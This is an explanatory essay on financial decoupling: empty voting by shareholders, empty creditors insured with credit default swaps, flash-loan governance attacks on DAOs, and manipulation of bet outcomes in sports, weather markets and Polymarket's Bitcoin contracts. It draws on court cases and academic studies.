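These disputes came to light because someone sued, a regulator investigated or a vote went unexpectedly wrong. Hu and Black tried to collect a wider set of examples. Their list of decoupling cases grew from 21 in 2006 to over 80, from more than 20 countries, in 2008. They remark that it seems to grow almost every time one of them gives a talk and asks the audience for examples.

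Many of the cases in that count involve the reverse of empty voting, in which investors have exposure without votes, usually to avoid disclosing a large stake. The count therefore doesn't show how many shareholders voted against their own companies. For example, a group of Austrian and Russian investors secretly built a 32% position in the Swiss engineering firm Sulzer with the help of options and then bid for the whole company, so they had no reason to want it to fail.

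In other cases managers gave votes to holders they expected to support them. A Hungarian company facing a takeover bought back 40% of its own shares and lent them to banks, which got the votes without the price risk. In 1991 the US company NCR set up an employee share plan to fend off a takeover by AT&T. Each employee received one share outright and 228 more that would become theirs over 25 years, and all the shares carried votes. An Ohio court ruled against the plan. The people who gain from such arrangements may well want the company to prosper, but they also want to keep their jobs.

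Hedged shareholders sometimes vote against each other. When the French insurer AXA was buying its US rival MONY in 2004, it issued bonds that investors could convert into cheap AXA shares only if the deal went through. Hu and Black report that MONY shares were apparently bought both by bondholders, to vote for the deal, and by investors who had sold the bonds short, to vote against it. Neither group's vote depended on whether the price was good for MONY.

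The list shows that decoupling was practical and widespread, but not how often it changed a result. Data on stock loans come closer to measuring that. The rise in lending that Christoffersen and colleagues found on record dates gave borrowers an extra 0.055% of the votes on average. That is far too little to swing most decisions, although the average may include a few very large positions, and the data came from only one bank.

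Hu and Black summarise an earlier draft of the same study, which found that borrowing rose more at companies with poor results, before close votes, and where shareholder proposals got more support. This looks more like investors trying to discipline bad managers than sabotage. It doesn't rule out sabotage, since borrowed votes would also be most useful to a saboteur when the vote is close.

*The Role of Institutional Investors in Voting* (Aggarwal, Saffi and Sturgess, 2015) uses stock-lending data to show that lenders can also take their votes back. Before record dates, institutions recall shares they have lent, or stop offering shares to borrowers, so that they can vote. Recalls are more common at companies with weak governance or poor performance, and on proposals where good governance is likely to be worth more. When institutions recall more shares, management gets less support in the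 vote that follows. Shares available to borrow therefore tend to become scarcer when votes matter most, which makes a Henderson-style plan harder but not impossible.

### The case for empty voting

Some empty voters want the company to do better. The hedge fund Laxey owned about 1% of the property company British Land in 2002. It borrowed 42 million more shares just before the record date and used over 9% of the votes at the annual meeting to support a plan to break up the company. British Land's chairman complained of a "rent-a-vote" strategy. The fund manager Hermes, well known for championing good corporate governance, had unknowingly lent some of the shares and later apologised. But Laxey's 1% stake gave it a reason to vote for whatever would raise the share price.

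Small shareholders have little reason to study a proposal, because their votes rarely change the result. If they lend their shares to someone who has studied it and also wants the share price to rise, everyone can gain. Christoffersen and colleagues use this to explain why the price of votes is close to zero.

Brav and Mathews (2011), in *Empty Voting and the Efficiency of Corporate Governance*, test this argument in a model where the informed trader can separate votes from shares by borrowing shares, hedging, or selling between the record date and the meeting. The trader sometimes ends up short and votes to reduce the company's value. Even so, the trader's presence can improve decisions on average, particularly when other shareholders often vote the wrong way.

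As a simplified example, suppose that ordinary shareholders choose the better option 60% of the time. An informed trader then gains control of the vote, and votes for the better option eight times out of ten and deliberately against it twice. The company now gets the better result 80% of the time. If the other shareholders would have been right 95% of the time, the same trader would make the company's results worse.

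This defence works well for Laxey, but it depends on how often informed voters have positive exposure. When a voter wants the wrong result, better information only helps them find it. Hu and Black similarly think empty voting by outside investors can strengthen oversight of managers, but they find it troubling when the voter's overall interest is negative.

Whether other investors can see these positions may matter too. *A Theory of Empty Voting and Hidden Ownership*, by Jordan Barry, John William Hatfield and Scott Duke Kominers (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), formally models how derivatives markets and shareholder votes interact. Its main result is that decoupling can make markets unstable and inefficient when positions are hidden, while in transparent markets outcomes are more predictable and decoupling can improve efficiency. Perry fits the hidden case fairly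 well, since secrecy about who held the votes made its plan more profitable.

### Funds that own both sides of a merger

Perry built its position deliberately, but a fund can also gain from an overpriced merger if it happens to own a larger share of the target than of the buyer. *Cross-Ownership, Returns, and Voting in Mergers* (Matvos and Ostrovsky, 2008) examines whether such holdings affect how funds vote.

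They found that institutions holding shares in the buyer didn't lose money on average when a merger was announced, because gains on their shares in the target made up for losses on the buyer. They also found that when the buyer's share price fell on the announcement, mutual funds that held shares in both companies were significantly more likely to vote for the merger than funds that held shares only in the buyer.

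This is the best systematic evidence that holdings outside a company change how shareholders vote inside it. It compares funds facing the same merger, so the result doesn't just reflect differences in merger quality. Funds that own both companies could still differ in other ways, such as being more inclined to support management. Overpaying hurts shareholders who own only the buyer, but the votes aren't necessarily bad for the economy or for the funds' own investors, since the extra money goes to the target's shareholders.

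Hu and Hamermesh attribute the spread of such conflicts to indexing and the size of modern asset managers. They write that conflicts also arise, regardless of a fund's holdings, because some institutions vote for environmental or social policies that lower the value of the shares.

Conflicts that do come from a fund's holdings create a problem for courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Judges there give weight to a shareholder vote on a conflicted deal only if the voters are informed, free from coercion and "disinterested". The last condition essentially means that voters have a financial reason to favor a higher share price. M-Flex's charter gave minority shareholders a separate vote based on much the same idea. Hu and Hamermesh warned in a 2023 article that the largest asset managers would often fail the "disinterested" test. Excluding their votes would give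 more power to individual investors and activist funds.

Hu and Hamermesh (2024) say that applying the test properly is also nearly impossible. Even for the most transparent institutions, public data fall far short of what a court would need to work out their incentives, and subpoenas can't supply the rest. This is a reason to be cautious about any estimate of how many shareholders have negative exposure, including their own claim that such exposure is surprisingly common.

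### Borrowed votes on blockchains

The clearest proven harm from borrowed votes comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members of a DAO vote with digital tokens on changes to the software that holds its money. A token normally combines a vote with exposure to the token's price, much as a share does. "Flash loans" can separate the two by letting someone borrow a huge sum without collateral, as long as they repay it within the same blockchain transaction. If they don't, the software cancels the whole transaction.

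In October 2020, the developers of B.Protocol, a lending service, used a flash loan to get about 13,000 voting tokens in MakerDAO, worth roughly $7 million. They voted for a proposal that gave their own service access to MakerDAO's price data, and returned the tokens immediately. MakerDAO lost no money, but the episode showed that someone with almost no stake could help decide a vote.

The attack on Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to stay at $1, was far more damaging. In April 2022 an attacker proposed transferring the project's funds to themselves. Beanstalk's rules let a proposal take effect as soon as it was a day old and had two-thirds of the votes. A day later the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, turned it into deposits that carried votes, approved the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans, all in one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182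 million, of which the attacker kept close to $80 million.

The attacker stole this money directly, so they didn't need to bet against Beanstalk. Borrowing the votes still mattered, because an attacker who had bought two-thirds of them would have suffered most of the losses. The attacker also faced none of the obstacles that stopped Perry and Mason. Mylan's merger collapsed months after Perry bought votes in the company, and Telus had time to bring a new proposal and take it to court. Beanstalk's software carried out the vote at once, before anyone could object.

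## Do insured creditors push firms into bankruptcy?

A company that can't repay its debts often asks its lenders to accept less, and it goes bankrupt if enough of them refuse. A lender that has bought credit default swaps may prefer bankruptcy. Hu and Black call this an "empty creditor", a lender that keeps its rights but has insured away the loss from default.

Empty creditors seem to exist and to bargain harder than other lenders. They probably also make bankruptcy more likely for companies that are already weak, though studies disagree. The effect on a typical healthy company looks small.

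### When refusing pays

Suppose a company owes a lender $100, and the lender would recover $40 in bankruptcy. The company makes an exchange offer, asking the lender to swap the old debt for new debt worth $70. An uninsured lender is $30 better off accepting.

Now suppose the lender has bought swaps with a face value of N dollars. They cover the part of the debt that bankruptcy wipes out, so they pay 0.6N dollars if the company goes bankrupt and nothing if the exchange succeeds. If the lender's refusal is enough to make the exchange fail, it gets $70 by accepting and 40 + 0.6N dollars by refusing, so it does better by refusing once N exceeds 50.

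Hu and Black give the example of an investor with $200 million of bonds and $500 million of swaps, who gains whenever the company defaults. But a lender with much less insurance may still refuse a rescue. With $60 of swaps, the lender in our earlier example gets $76 in bankruptcy, which is less than full repayment, so it would still like the company to recover. Once full repayment is no longer possible, though, it prefers bankruptcy to the $70 it would get from the exchange. Its net exposure is therefore positive if the alternative to bankruptcy is full repayment, but negative if the alternative is the exchange.

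This argument depends on the swap not paying out when lenders agree to an exchange. Mengle (2009) explains in *The Empty Creditor Hypothesis* that restructuring was a standard trigger for North American swaps until April 2009, but only if it bound every holder of the debt. Exchange offers bind only those who accept, so they didn't trigger the swaps even then.

### Why a tougher lender can help the borrower

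The standard model of this problem is in Bolton and Oehmke's *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (2010). In it, a company borrows to pay for a project that produces cash at two dates. The lender can't verify how much cash the company has at the first date. A company that misses its payment may be short of money, or it may be hiding the money to get a discount, which economists call strategic default. The lender can then force the company into bankruptcy, which destroys value, or negotiate for a share of the later cash.

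Insurance makes strategic default less attractive. Suppose a company owes $100 and has the money, but claims it can afford only $70. An uninsured lender who would get $40 in bankruptcy may well settle for $70. A lender with $100 of swaps would get $100 in bankruptcy and will refuse, so the owners have to pay in full if they want to keep the business.

This can help the company too, because lenders will lend more if they expect to get more back. If the lender expects the owners to bargain the debt down to $70, it will lend at most $70 (ignoring interest), and a project that costs $80 doesn't go ahead. If the lender can credibly refuse a discount, it will fund the project.

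Some evidence supports this benefit. Lofchie's *ISDA Report Concludes That Single-Name CDS Market Has "Positive Impact"* reports that a review of over 260 papers concluded that swaps increase the supply of credit to many companies. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, commissioned the review. Bolton and Oehmke cite research that found better borrowing terms mainly for safe and transparent companies.

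The harm comes when the company really can't pay. Bolton and Oehmke show that lenders then choose too much insurance, even at a fair price. In a simplified example, a company has missed a payment. Outside bankruptcy, its business has a 70% chance of being worth $90 and a 30% chance of being worth $60. In bankruptcy, the lender recovers $40. Both sides learn what the business is worth before they negotiate, and they split equally any value above what the lender could get by refusing a deal. The swaps again pay 60 cents per dollar insured, and the seller charges the average payout.

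| Amount insured | Lender's average return, after paying for the swaps | Owners' average return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60.50 | $20.50 | $81 |
| About $33 | $70.50 | $10.50 | $81 |
| About $83 | $75 | $0 | $75 |

With $33 of swaps, the lender can get $60 by refusing, so it drives a harder bargain but still reaches a deal whether the business is worth $60 or $90. With $83 of swaps, it can get $90 by refusing. It then takes the full value of a $90 business, but if the business is worth only $60, no deal is possible and the company goes bankrupt. The lender gains $4.50 on average from the extra insurance, while the owners lose $10.50. The $6 difference is the average cost of the unnecessary bankruptcies.

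The owners would pay the lender to stop at $33, but they usually can't see how many swaps it holds. Bolton and Oehmke therefore think disclosure could help, by letting borrowers and lenders write limits on insurance into their contracts. They argue against taking votes away from every insured lender, because that would also remove the protection against strategic default.

### Do companies with swaps go bankrupt more often?

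Between June 1997 and April 2009, trading in swaps began on 901 North American companies. Subrahmanyam, Tang and Wang (2012), in *Does the Tail Wag the Dog*, compared these companies with others that had no swaps. They found that the probability of bankruptcy rose from 0.14% to 0.33% once trading began, and that credit ratings fell by about half a notch over the next two years.

By this estimate, the risk more than doubles but is still very small. The estimate is based on few events, because only 60 of the 1,628 bankruptcies in the sample were of companies with swaps.

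Swap trading might also begin because lenders expect trouble, in which case the trouble would lead to the swaps. Subrahmanyam and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching companies with swaps to companies without them that had looked equally close to default beforehand. They also estimated how likely each company was to have swaps traded on it and corrected the bankruptcy estimates for this. The effect remained, but these methods can't fully adjust for bad news that lenders knew and researchers didn't.

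More convincingly, the effect was stronger for companies with more swaps outstanding and for those whose swaps excluded restructuring. The restructuring clause matters a lot to a lender deciding whether to accept a deal, but it shouldn't have mattered much if insured lenders had merely become careless about monitoring borrowers. ISDA called the study "interesting but not conclusive" because so many other factors affect whether a company restructures or goes bankrupt.

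Lenders also have more need for insurance when they bargain with powerful shareholders, who could otherwise force them to accept poor terms. Colonnello, Efing and Zucchi (2016), in *Shareholder Bargaining Power and the Emergence of Empty Creditors*, found more swaps on companies with such shareholders, and found that swaps increased these companies' bankruptcy risk. Another version of the study, *Empty Creditors and Strong Shareholders* (2016), reports that after swap trading began, the market value of companies with powerful shareholders fell by 8.8% relative to other companies, and their investment fell by 7%. Their distance to default, a measure of how far a company is from being unable to cover its debts, fell by 7.9%. For these companies, the harm seems to outweigh the benefit of easier borrowing.

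### A change in German law

The most informative test comes from Germany, where a change in the law removed insured lenders' incentive to prefer bankruptcy but left the swaps in place. Before 2012, German law made it very hard to restructure a company's debts. European swaps covered restructurings, but these hardly ever happened in Germany, so swaps on German companies in practice paid out only in bankruptcy. A 2012 reform let lenders exchange debt for shares as part of a restructuring, which would also trigger the swaps. The insured lender in the $100 example would then collect on its swaps either way, so it would prefer whichever outcome left the debt worth more.

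*Identifying Empty Creditors with a Shock and Micro-Data* (Degryse, Gündüz and colleagues, 2021) compares 40 German companies that had swaps with 1,088 that didn't, using banks' own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. For companies with swaps, the average estimate fell from 1.45% before the reform to 0.56% after it. For the others, it rose from 1.67% to 2.09%. Companies with swaps therefore improved by 1.3 percentage points relative to those without, and in the main statistical analysis, the effect is up to 2 points.

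Unlike most researchers, Degryse and colleagues could see how many swaps each bank held on each borrower. The fall in risk was larger where lenders had more insurance, by 1.1 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the hedge ratio. Before the reform, the ratio averaged $1.40 of swaps for every dollar of credit, so some lenders were over-insured, but at the median company it was 36 cents.

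The effect on risk was just as uneven. The median estimated risk fell from 0.32% to 0.16% for companies with swaps and from 0.32% to 0.24% for the others, a difference of 0.08 percentage points. Most of the average effect must therefore come from a few risky companies. Consistent with this, Degryse and colleagues found no effect on financially safe ones.

The companies with swaps were also much larger, with typical assets around 50 times those of the comparison group even after matching. Large companies with many lenders might have gained more from the reform for reasons unrelated to swaps. Degryse and colleagues report that the result holds when they control for size and when they compare German companies with other European companies that had swaps. But with only 40 companies and no count of actual bankruptcies, the 2-point figure is best read as a rough estimate for an unusual group.

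### What happens once a company is in trouble?

*Do Empty Creditors Matter*, by Danis, studies exchange offers that US companies already in distress made to their bondholders between 2006 and 2011. On average, 54% of bondholders took part, but participation was 29% lower if swaps were traded on the company's debt. Danis also looked at the period around the "Big Bang" protocol of April 2009, which removed restructuring as a trigger from standard North American swaps. The published version concludes that swaps make it harder for companies to reduce their debts out of court.

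But a failed or partial exchange doesn't always end in bankruptcy. Bedendo, Cathcart and El-Jahel, in *Distressed Debt Restructuring in the Presence of Credit Default Swaps*, examined 163 defaults by US companies from January 2007 to June 2011, each either a bankruptcy or a completed exchange. Of the 69 companies with swaps on their debt, 61% had gone bankrupt, compared with 60% of the other 94. Among companies whose swaps traded most actively, the share was 52%. The paper also found no effect of swaps after adjusting for debt levels and other differences.

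This is good evidence against a very large effect, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one. With groups of 69 and 94, a true gap of around 15 percentage points could easily go undetected.

Bedendo and colleagues did find that lenders got more in exchanges at companies where empty creditors were likely. This fits the bargaining part of Bolton and Oehmke's model, in which the company sees that lenders might refuse and improves its offer. In the $100 example, a lender with $60 of swaps would take a deal worth $77. The company avoids bankruptcy, but it pays $7 more than its original offer because of the swaps.

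Companies can also work around lenders who refuse. Narayanan and Uzmanoglu (2018) found that companies directed their offers at junior bondholders, who are repaid after senior creditors and are more likely to accept. This helped the companies cut their debts and avoid bankruptcy.

Bedendo and colleagues' results also cast doubt on newspaper reports that blamed empty creditors for several bankruptcies after the financial crisis, including those of General Motors, LyondellBasell and Six Flags. Using a model fitted only to companies without swaps, they estimated how likely such companies were to choose bankruptcy over an exchange. The model put the chance of bankruptcy above 50% for four of the five famous cases they checked, all but the directory publisher R.H. Donnelley, so those four companies may have been too weak to save.

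### Why do the studies disagree?

Part of the disagreement is about who holds the swaps. Most researchers can see only that swaps on a company exist, and they use this as a sign that its lenders are insured. But the buyers may be speculators who have lent the company nothing and have no say in a restructuring. Bedendo and colleagues say they can't test the empty-creditor hypothesis directly because nobody publishes the insured share of a company's debt.

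Studies with more detailed data still disagree. Degryse and colleagues describe a study by Caglio, Darst and Parolin that used detailed records of US banks' swaps and loans and found no statistically significant effect on borrowers' probability of default. The German study used similarly detailed records and did find an effect. The US study also found that the usual aggregate measures could overstate hedging of risky companies' debt by as much as 45%.

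The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things. Swaps can raise the risk of default even if no lender refuses a reasonable deal, because a company that can borrow more may take on more debt. They can also reduce default by discouraging strategic default, in which a company pretends it can't pay. The US study measured the combined effect of all these influences. In Germany before 2012, companies could rarely restructure, so there was little opportunity for strategic default. Degryse and colleagues also found no significant change in borrowing after the reform. Their estimate therefore comes closer to isolating the effect of lenders who want bankruptcy.

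The studies also start at different points. Subrahmanyam and colleagues follow companies from before the first swap, while Bedendo and colleagues look mainly at companies that have already defaulted. If insured lenders push more companies into crisis but don't change what happens afterwards, only the first approach will detect the effect. Bedendo and colleagues also looked for problems at an earlier stage and found none, but that test has the same data limits.

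The best-supported claim is that insurance makes lenders tougher, which fits both the lower participation that Danis found and the higher payments that Bedendo and colleagues found. It is plausible that insurance also causes bankruptcies, mainly among weak companies, but the evidence for this is less direct.

### Would the sellers of insurance prevent it?

Mengle, who was ISDA's head of research, argued that deliberate over-insurance would rarely make money because sellers raise their prices when a company gets into trouble. In November 2008, a few months before the paper company Abitibi defaulted, insuring its debt cost 83% of face value up front, plus 5% a year. A lender with $10 million of bonds that wanted $20 million of protection would have paid $16.6 million immediately. The swaps could pay at most $20 million, so the lender stood to gain no more than $3.4 million. It would have lost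 most of the $16.6 million if Abitibi had survived.

This is a strong argument against buying swaps at the last minute to block a rescue, though it works less well against lenders who bought early. Mengle grants that someone who foresaw a healthy company's failure could profit, but treats this as a rare windfall. A bank that routinely insures its loans doesn't need that foresight. It already holds the swaps when trouble comes, so a high price doesn't deter it. In Bolton and Oehmke's model, lenders over-insure even when swaps are fairly priced.

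Mengle's statistics are weaker because they count only successful restructurings and leave out any that insured lenders blocked. He points out that 21 companies restructured out of court in 2008 and early 2009, and that swaps were available on 11 of them. This shows only that swaps don't make restructuring impossible.

Sellers of the swaps could also pay to prevent a default, although Mengle doesn't make this argument. In the $100 example, a fully insured lender gets $100 by refusing and $70 by accepting, while the seller owes $60 if the company goes bankrupt. The seller could pay the lender $31 to accept, which would leave the lender $1 better off and save the seller $29.

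Danis and Gamba describe a 2016 case in which two hedge funds, one of them Blackstone's credit business GSO, provided new financing to Norske Skog, a Norwegian paper company. The funds had sold credit default swaps on its debt, which gave them a reason to keep it out of bankruptcy. The company still went bankrupt in December 2017.

Such deals are easiest when one or two sellers have a lot at stake. If fifty sellers would each lose a little, each would rather let the others pay for the rescue. Sellers may also not know which lenders are insured. And if sellers regularly paid lenders to accept deals, lenders would have another reason to buy swaps and threaten to refuse.

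### Codere and Hovnanian: defaults by agreement

In some of the best-known disputes, the insured lender and the company worked together at the expense of the sellers. In 2013 GSO held swaps on Codere, a Spanish gambling company that badly needed money. GSO agreed to help with its financing if Codere paid the interest on some bonds a couple of days after the final deadline. Codere paid late, which triggered the swaps, and GSO reportedly made about $15 million.

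GSO tried a more elaborate version with the US homebuilder Hovnanian. It offered the company cheap loans, and Hovnanian agreed to miss an interest payment of about $1 million on bonds that one of its subsidiaries held. The missed payment would hurt no outside lender but would count as a default. Hovnanian also issued new long-term bonds with a low interest rate, which were bound to trade well below face value. Swaps pay the difference between the face value and the market price of a company's cheapest eligible bonds, so the new bonds would have increased GSO's payout.

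Solus, a fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued in January 2018. The court declined to block the deal, but in April the US derivatives regulator warned that manufactured defaults might amount to market manipulation. Hovnanian missed an interest payment on May 1. The funds settled later that month, and Hovnanian paid the interest before its grace period ran out, so the swaps never paid out.

Both deals clearly manipulated the outcome, but they weren't attempts to ruin the borrower. Codere and Hovnanian got financing on better terms than they could probably have found elsewhere, and the swap sellers were supposed to pay for it. A company can cause its own default almost for free, and a swap seller who would lose money from that default has no control over it.

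### Windstream and Aurelius

The US telecoms company Windstream went bankrupt after a dispute with an insured lender. In 2015 its subsidiaries transferred their copper and fibre-optic networks to a new property company and kept using them. The terms of one set of Windstream's bonds restricted selling assets and leasing them back. Windstream tried to get around this by having only the parent company sign the lease.

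Nobody formally objected for more than two years, until the hedge fund Aurelius gave notice in September 2017 that Windstream was in default. Aurelius owned more than the 25% of the bonds needed to give such a notice. Windstream responded by issuing more than $560 million of new bonds of the same kind to friendlier investors, who voted to forgive any breach.

On February 15, 2019, the judge ruled for Aurelius in *U.S. Bank National Association v. Windstream Services, LLC* (Furman, 2019). He found that the subsidiaries were in effect leasing back the networks. He also found the forgiveness vote invalid, partly because the exchange had increased Windstream's debt by about $40 million, which the bond terms didn't allow. He awarded Aurelius $310.5 million plus interest.

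The ruling allowed other lenders to demand immediate repayment of about $5.8 billion in loans and bonds, according to BloombergQuint. Windstream filed for bankruptcy on February 25, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Indenture Breach Ruling leads to Windstream Bankruptcy* (2019). Windstream's chief executive accused Aurelius of "predatory market manipulation" to profit from credit default swaps.

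The court established that Aurelius owned the bonds and that Windstream had broken their terms, but not what Aurelius stood to gain from a bankruptcy. Schiller and Berro (2019), in *Court Rejects Windstream's Defenses and Awards Aurelius $310.5 Million*, write that Aurelius had acquired both bonds and swaps before giving notice. Without knowing the size of the swap position, nobody can calculate Aurelius's net exposure. Judge Furman said that Windstream's attempt to use Aurelius's alleged misconduct as a defence bordered on frivolous, but he was ruling on whether Aurelius could enforce its contract, so his remark doesn't show that Aurelius wanted Windstream to survive.

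The award alone doesn't explain why an uninsured lender would have pressed the case so far. The bonds were unsecured, so once Windstream filed for bankruptcy, Aurelius had to compete with many other creditors for whatever was left. An uninsured lender would normally have preferred to be paid to drop the claim. But Aurelius may have expected such a settlement, or hoped to profit from bonds it had bought cheaply.

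It isn't clear how much Aurelius made from its swaps either. After the ruling, a committee that decides when swaps pay out concluded that Windstream's failure to repay the bonds in 2017 didn't count as a default under the swaps. Jones Day's *Windstream* (2019) attributes this to the committee's earlier decision and to the time that had passed. The bankruptcy filing was a separate trigger, but only for swaps still in force in February 2019.

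The case does weaken one of Mengle's arguments. In 2009 he wrote that he couldn't see how an over-insured investor could make bankruptcy more likely, except by refusing to support a restructuring. Aurelius found another way, by enforcing a term that Windstream had broken years earlier. Aurelius didn't need to persuade other lenders, because holding 25% of one set of bonds was enough to start the process.

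### How contracts have changed

In 2019 ISDA changed its standard swap terms to deal with cases like Hovnanian's. A missed payment now triggers the swaps only if it results from or leads to a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. Another change limits the extra payout from bonds that a company issues well below face value. From January 2020, the new terms also apply to older swaps if both parties have signed up to them.

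Hovnanian's plan would probably fail this test, since a fairly healthy company was going to skip a small payment to its own subsidiary. Codere is a harder case because it paid late at GSO's request but was also in serious financial trouble, so the two sides could have argued at length about what caused the late payment. The new terms wouldn't have affected the Windstream case, since Windstream actually went bankrupt.

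Borrowers responded to Windstream by adding "net-short" terms to some loans and bonds from 2019. These terms take away a lender's vote, or its right to declare a default, if its bets against the company exceed what it has lent. The lender usually has to state that it isn't net short. Banks and market makers are often exempt because they hold large swap positions for other reasons. Some contracts also bar lenders from declaring a default over anything the company publicly reported more than two years earlier. Aurelius gave notice about 29 months after Windstream's transaction, so such a time limit could have stopped it regardless of what swaps it held.

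The net-short test catches only the most heavily insured lenders. In the $100 example, a lender is net short when it holds more than $100 of swaps, but it prefers bankruptcy to the exchange once it holds more than $50. A lender with $80 of swaps could truthfully say that it isn't net short, keep its vote and use it to block the rescue. The lender in the over-insurance example, with $83 of swaps, would pass the test too. A lower threshold would catch more of these lenders, but it would take votes from banks with ordinary hedges and weaken the protection against strategic default.

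Enforcement is also difficult because the borrower generally can't see who holds swaps and has to rely on what the lender says. A fund might also keep its bonds and swaps in separate affiliates, so these terms often count the positions of affiliates that work together.

There is little evidence on how well either change has worked. No prominent deal like Hovnanian's seems to have followed, but such deals were rare before 2019, and the regulator's warning and the risk of lawsuits may have discouraged them anyway. When a net-short term works, the effect is also hard to see, because the lender it deters never declares a default.

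## Do people change the events they have bet on?

Some people do, although only a few cases have been proved in court. The motive is often easier to establish than in a shareholder vote or a bankruptcy, because a bet is tied to one event and one date, and the bettor's stake may become known afterwards. But many of the suspicious bets in the news probably involve people who learned a result early and did not change it.

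Suppose people are betting on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Someone could warm the thermometer that settles the bet, even though nobody can warm the city. That would be outcome manipulation, just as changing the event itself would be. An employee of the weather service who sees the reading before everyone else and bets on it isn't manipulating the outcome.

### Changing the event

On April 11, 2017, three bombs exploded next to the team bus of Borussia Dortmund, a German football club, as it left a hotel for a Champions League match. They injured the defender Marc Bartra and a police officer. The bomber had borrowed money to buy put options on the club's shares. According to German federal prosecutors, he bought 15,000 options on the day of the attack, using the internet connection at the same hotel, where he had taken a room. They said he expected the shares to plunge if he killed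 or badly injured players. He left letters at the scene that pointed to Islamist terrorists.

The bomber admitted setting off the devices but said he had only wanted to cause a scare. In November 2018 a Dortmund court convicted him of attempted murder and sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The team had played its match the day after the attack, and the shares fell only slightly before recovering.

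The plan was poor, even leaving aside its cruelty. Like Duronio, who sabotaged PaineWebber's computers, the bomber could do a lot of harm but had little control over the share price, which depended on what investors expected the club to earn. He also faced a very long prison sentence and left a trading record that tied him to the attack.

A basketball player has much more control over the outcome of a bet on his own statistics. Jontay Porter played for the Toronto Raptors in the National Basketball Association (NBA), and bookmakers took bets on how many points, rebounds and assists he would get. According to a federal criminal complaint filed in Brooklyn, Porter had large gambling debts, and the people he owed encouraged him to clear them by leaving games early. On January 26, 2024, he left after about four minutes, complaining of an eye injury. On March 20, he left after less than three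 minutes, saying he felt ill.

One bettor had staked $80,000 on Porter doing badly in the March game, a bet that would have paid $1.1 million. The NBA said the bookmaker found the bet suspicious and froze it. The league banned Porter for life in April, and in July he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

The people who held these bets could reward Porter by cancelling his debts, which gave him much the same incentive as a bet of his own. A search of his betting accounts would therefore have missed part of his net exposure.

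In a November 2025 indictment, US prosecutors accused Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians baseball team, of agreeing with bettors in advance how they would throw particular pitches. The bettors allegedly won at least $400,000 on Clase's pitches. Both men pleaded not guilty. A pitcher doesn't fully control the outcome of a pitch, though. In May 2025 Clase allegedly threw one outside the strike zone as arranged, but the batter swung at it, so it counted as a strike and the bettors lost about $4,000.

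### Changing the measurement

In April 2026 someone appears to have tampered with a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket used the station's readings to settle its contracts on the highest daily temperature in Paris.

Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the temperature reading averaged 18°C on the afternoon of April 6, jumped to 22°C at about 7 p.m., and then dropped back. A Polymarket user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C.

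The temperature reading jumped again on April 15. It had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Humidity plunged at about the same time. One trader had bet $119 that the temperature would go above 18°C and made a $21,398 profit, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The bet was about 20 times the trader's usual amount, and the trader later deleted the account.

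A profit that large on $119 means each $1 contract cost about half a cent. By evening the day's high usually looks settled, so other traders will sell a bet on a late rise for almost nothing. Someone who can cause a late rise can therefore make a large profit from a small bet.

The physical evidence also suggests tampering. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area recorded the jump. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data processing system. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data.

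Users of online forums speculated that someone had warmed the sensor with a battery-powered hairdryer or a lighter. As of April 23, 2026, police were still investigating, and nobody had confirmed the cause or shown that the winning traders had tampered with the sensor.

The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than twice the usual volume. On April 19, Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to a weather station at Le Bourget airport. But it didn't cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losers, according to MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging*.

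The tampering could have harmed people who had nothing to do with the bets, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's readings for takeoffs and landings. Ruben Hallali, one of the meteorologists who reported the jumps, told Insurance Journal that errors in the data can be dangerous. He was watching the station closely because his company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport.

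Some contracts settle on news reports, so bettors may pressure a reporter to change the report instead of trying to change the event. An Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem, which might have changed who won the bet.

### Pushing the price of Bitcoin

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts provide evidence from thousands of bets. Dai and colleagues, who identified the 821 accounts with large gains on these contracts, first posted their study in June 2026. In each five-minute round, "up" pays $1 if Bitcoin ends at or above its starting price, and "down" pays $1 if it doesn't. Until August 2026, the result depended on a single reading at the end of the round, which combined prices from many exchanges. Traders could change this reading by moving the price of Bitcoin for a few seconds.

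Suppose Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with ten seconds left, and an "up" contract costs 8 cents. A trader buys 20,000 "up" contracts for $1,600 and then buys $1 million of Bitcoin, hoping to lift the price above the starting point. If the price ends above it, the contracts pay $20,000. Either way, the trader then sells the Bitcoin and loses perhaps $500 on fees and a slightly lower price. If the push works one time in three, the trader makes about $4,600 on average.

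Betting on Polymarket could affect the much larger Bitcoin market because a manipulator needs to outweigh only the last few seconds of Bitcoin trading. In the median round, people traded about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. The median price change over a whole round was less than 0.07%, so a tiny push could be enough to change the result.

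Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before and after Polymarket launched the contract on February 12, 2026. They measured net order flow, the gap between the amounts that traders were actively buying and selling. After the launch, net flow in the last ten seconds of a round rose by about 50%. The increase was 3.9 times as large in rounds where the two sides were still close to even, where a push is most likely to decide the result.

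In the ten seconds after a close round ended, Bitcoin's price also reversed about a quarter of its movement from the round's last ten seconds. After other rounds it reversed about a tenth, and before the launch there was no such reversal. News normally moves a price for longer than that, so the reversal suggests that some people were trading only to affect the reading. But most of the movement didn't reverse that quickly, and much of it may have come from ordinary trading.

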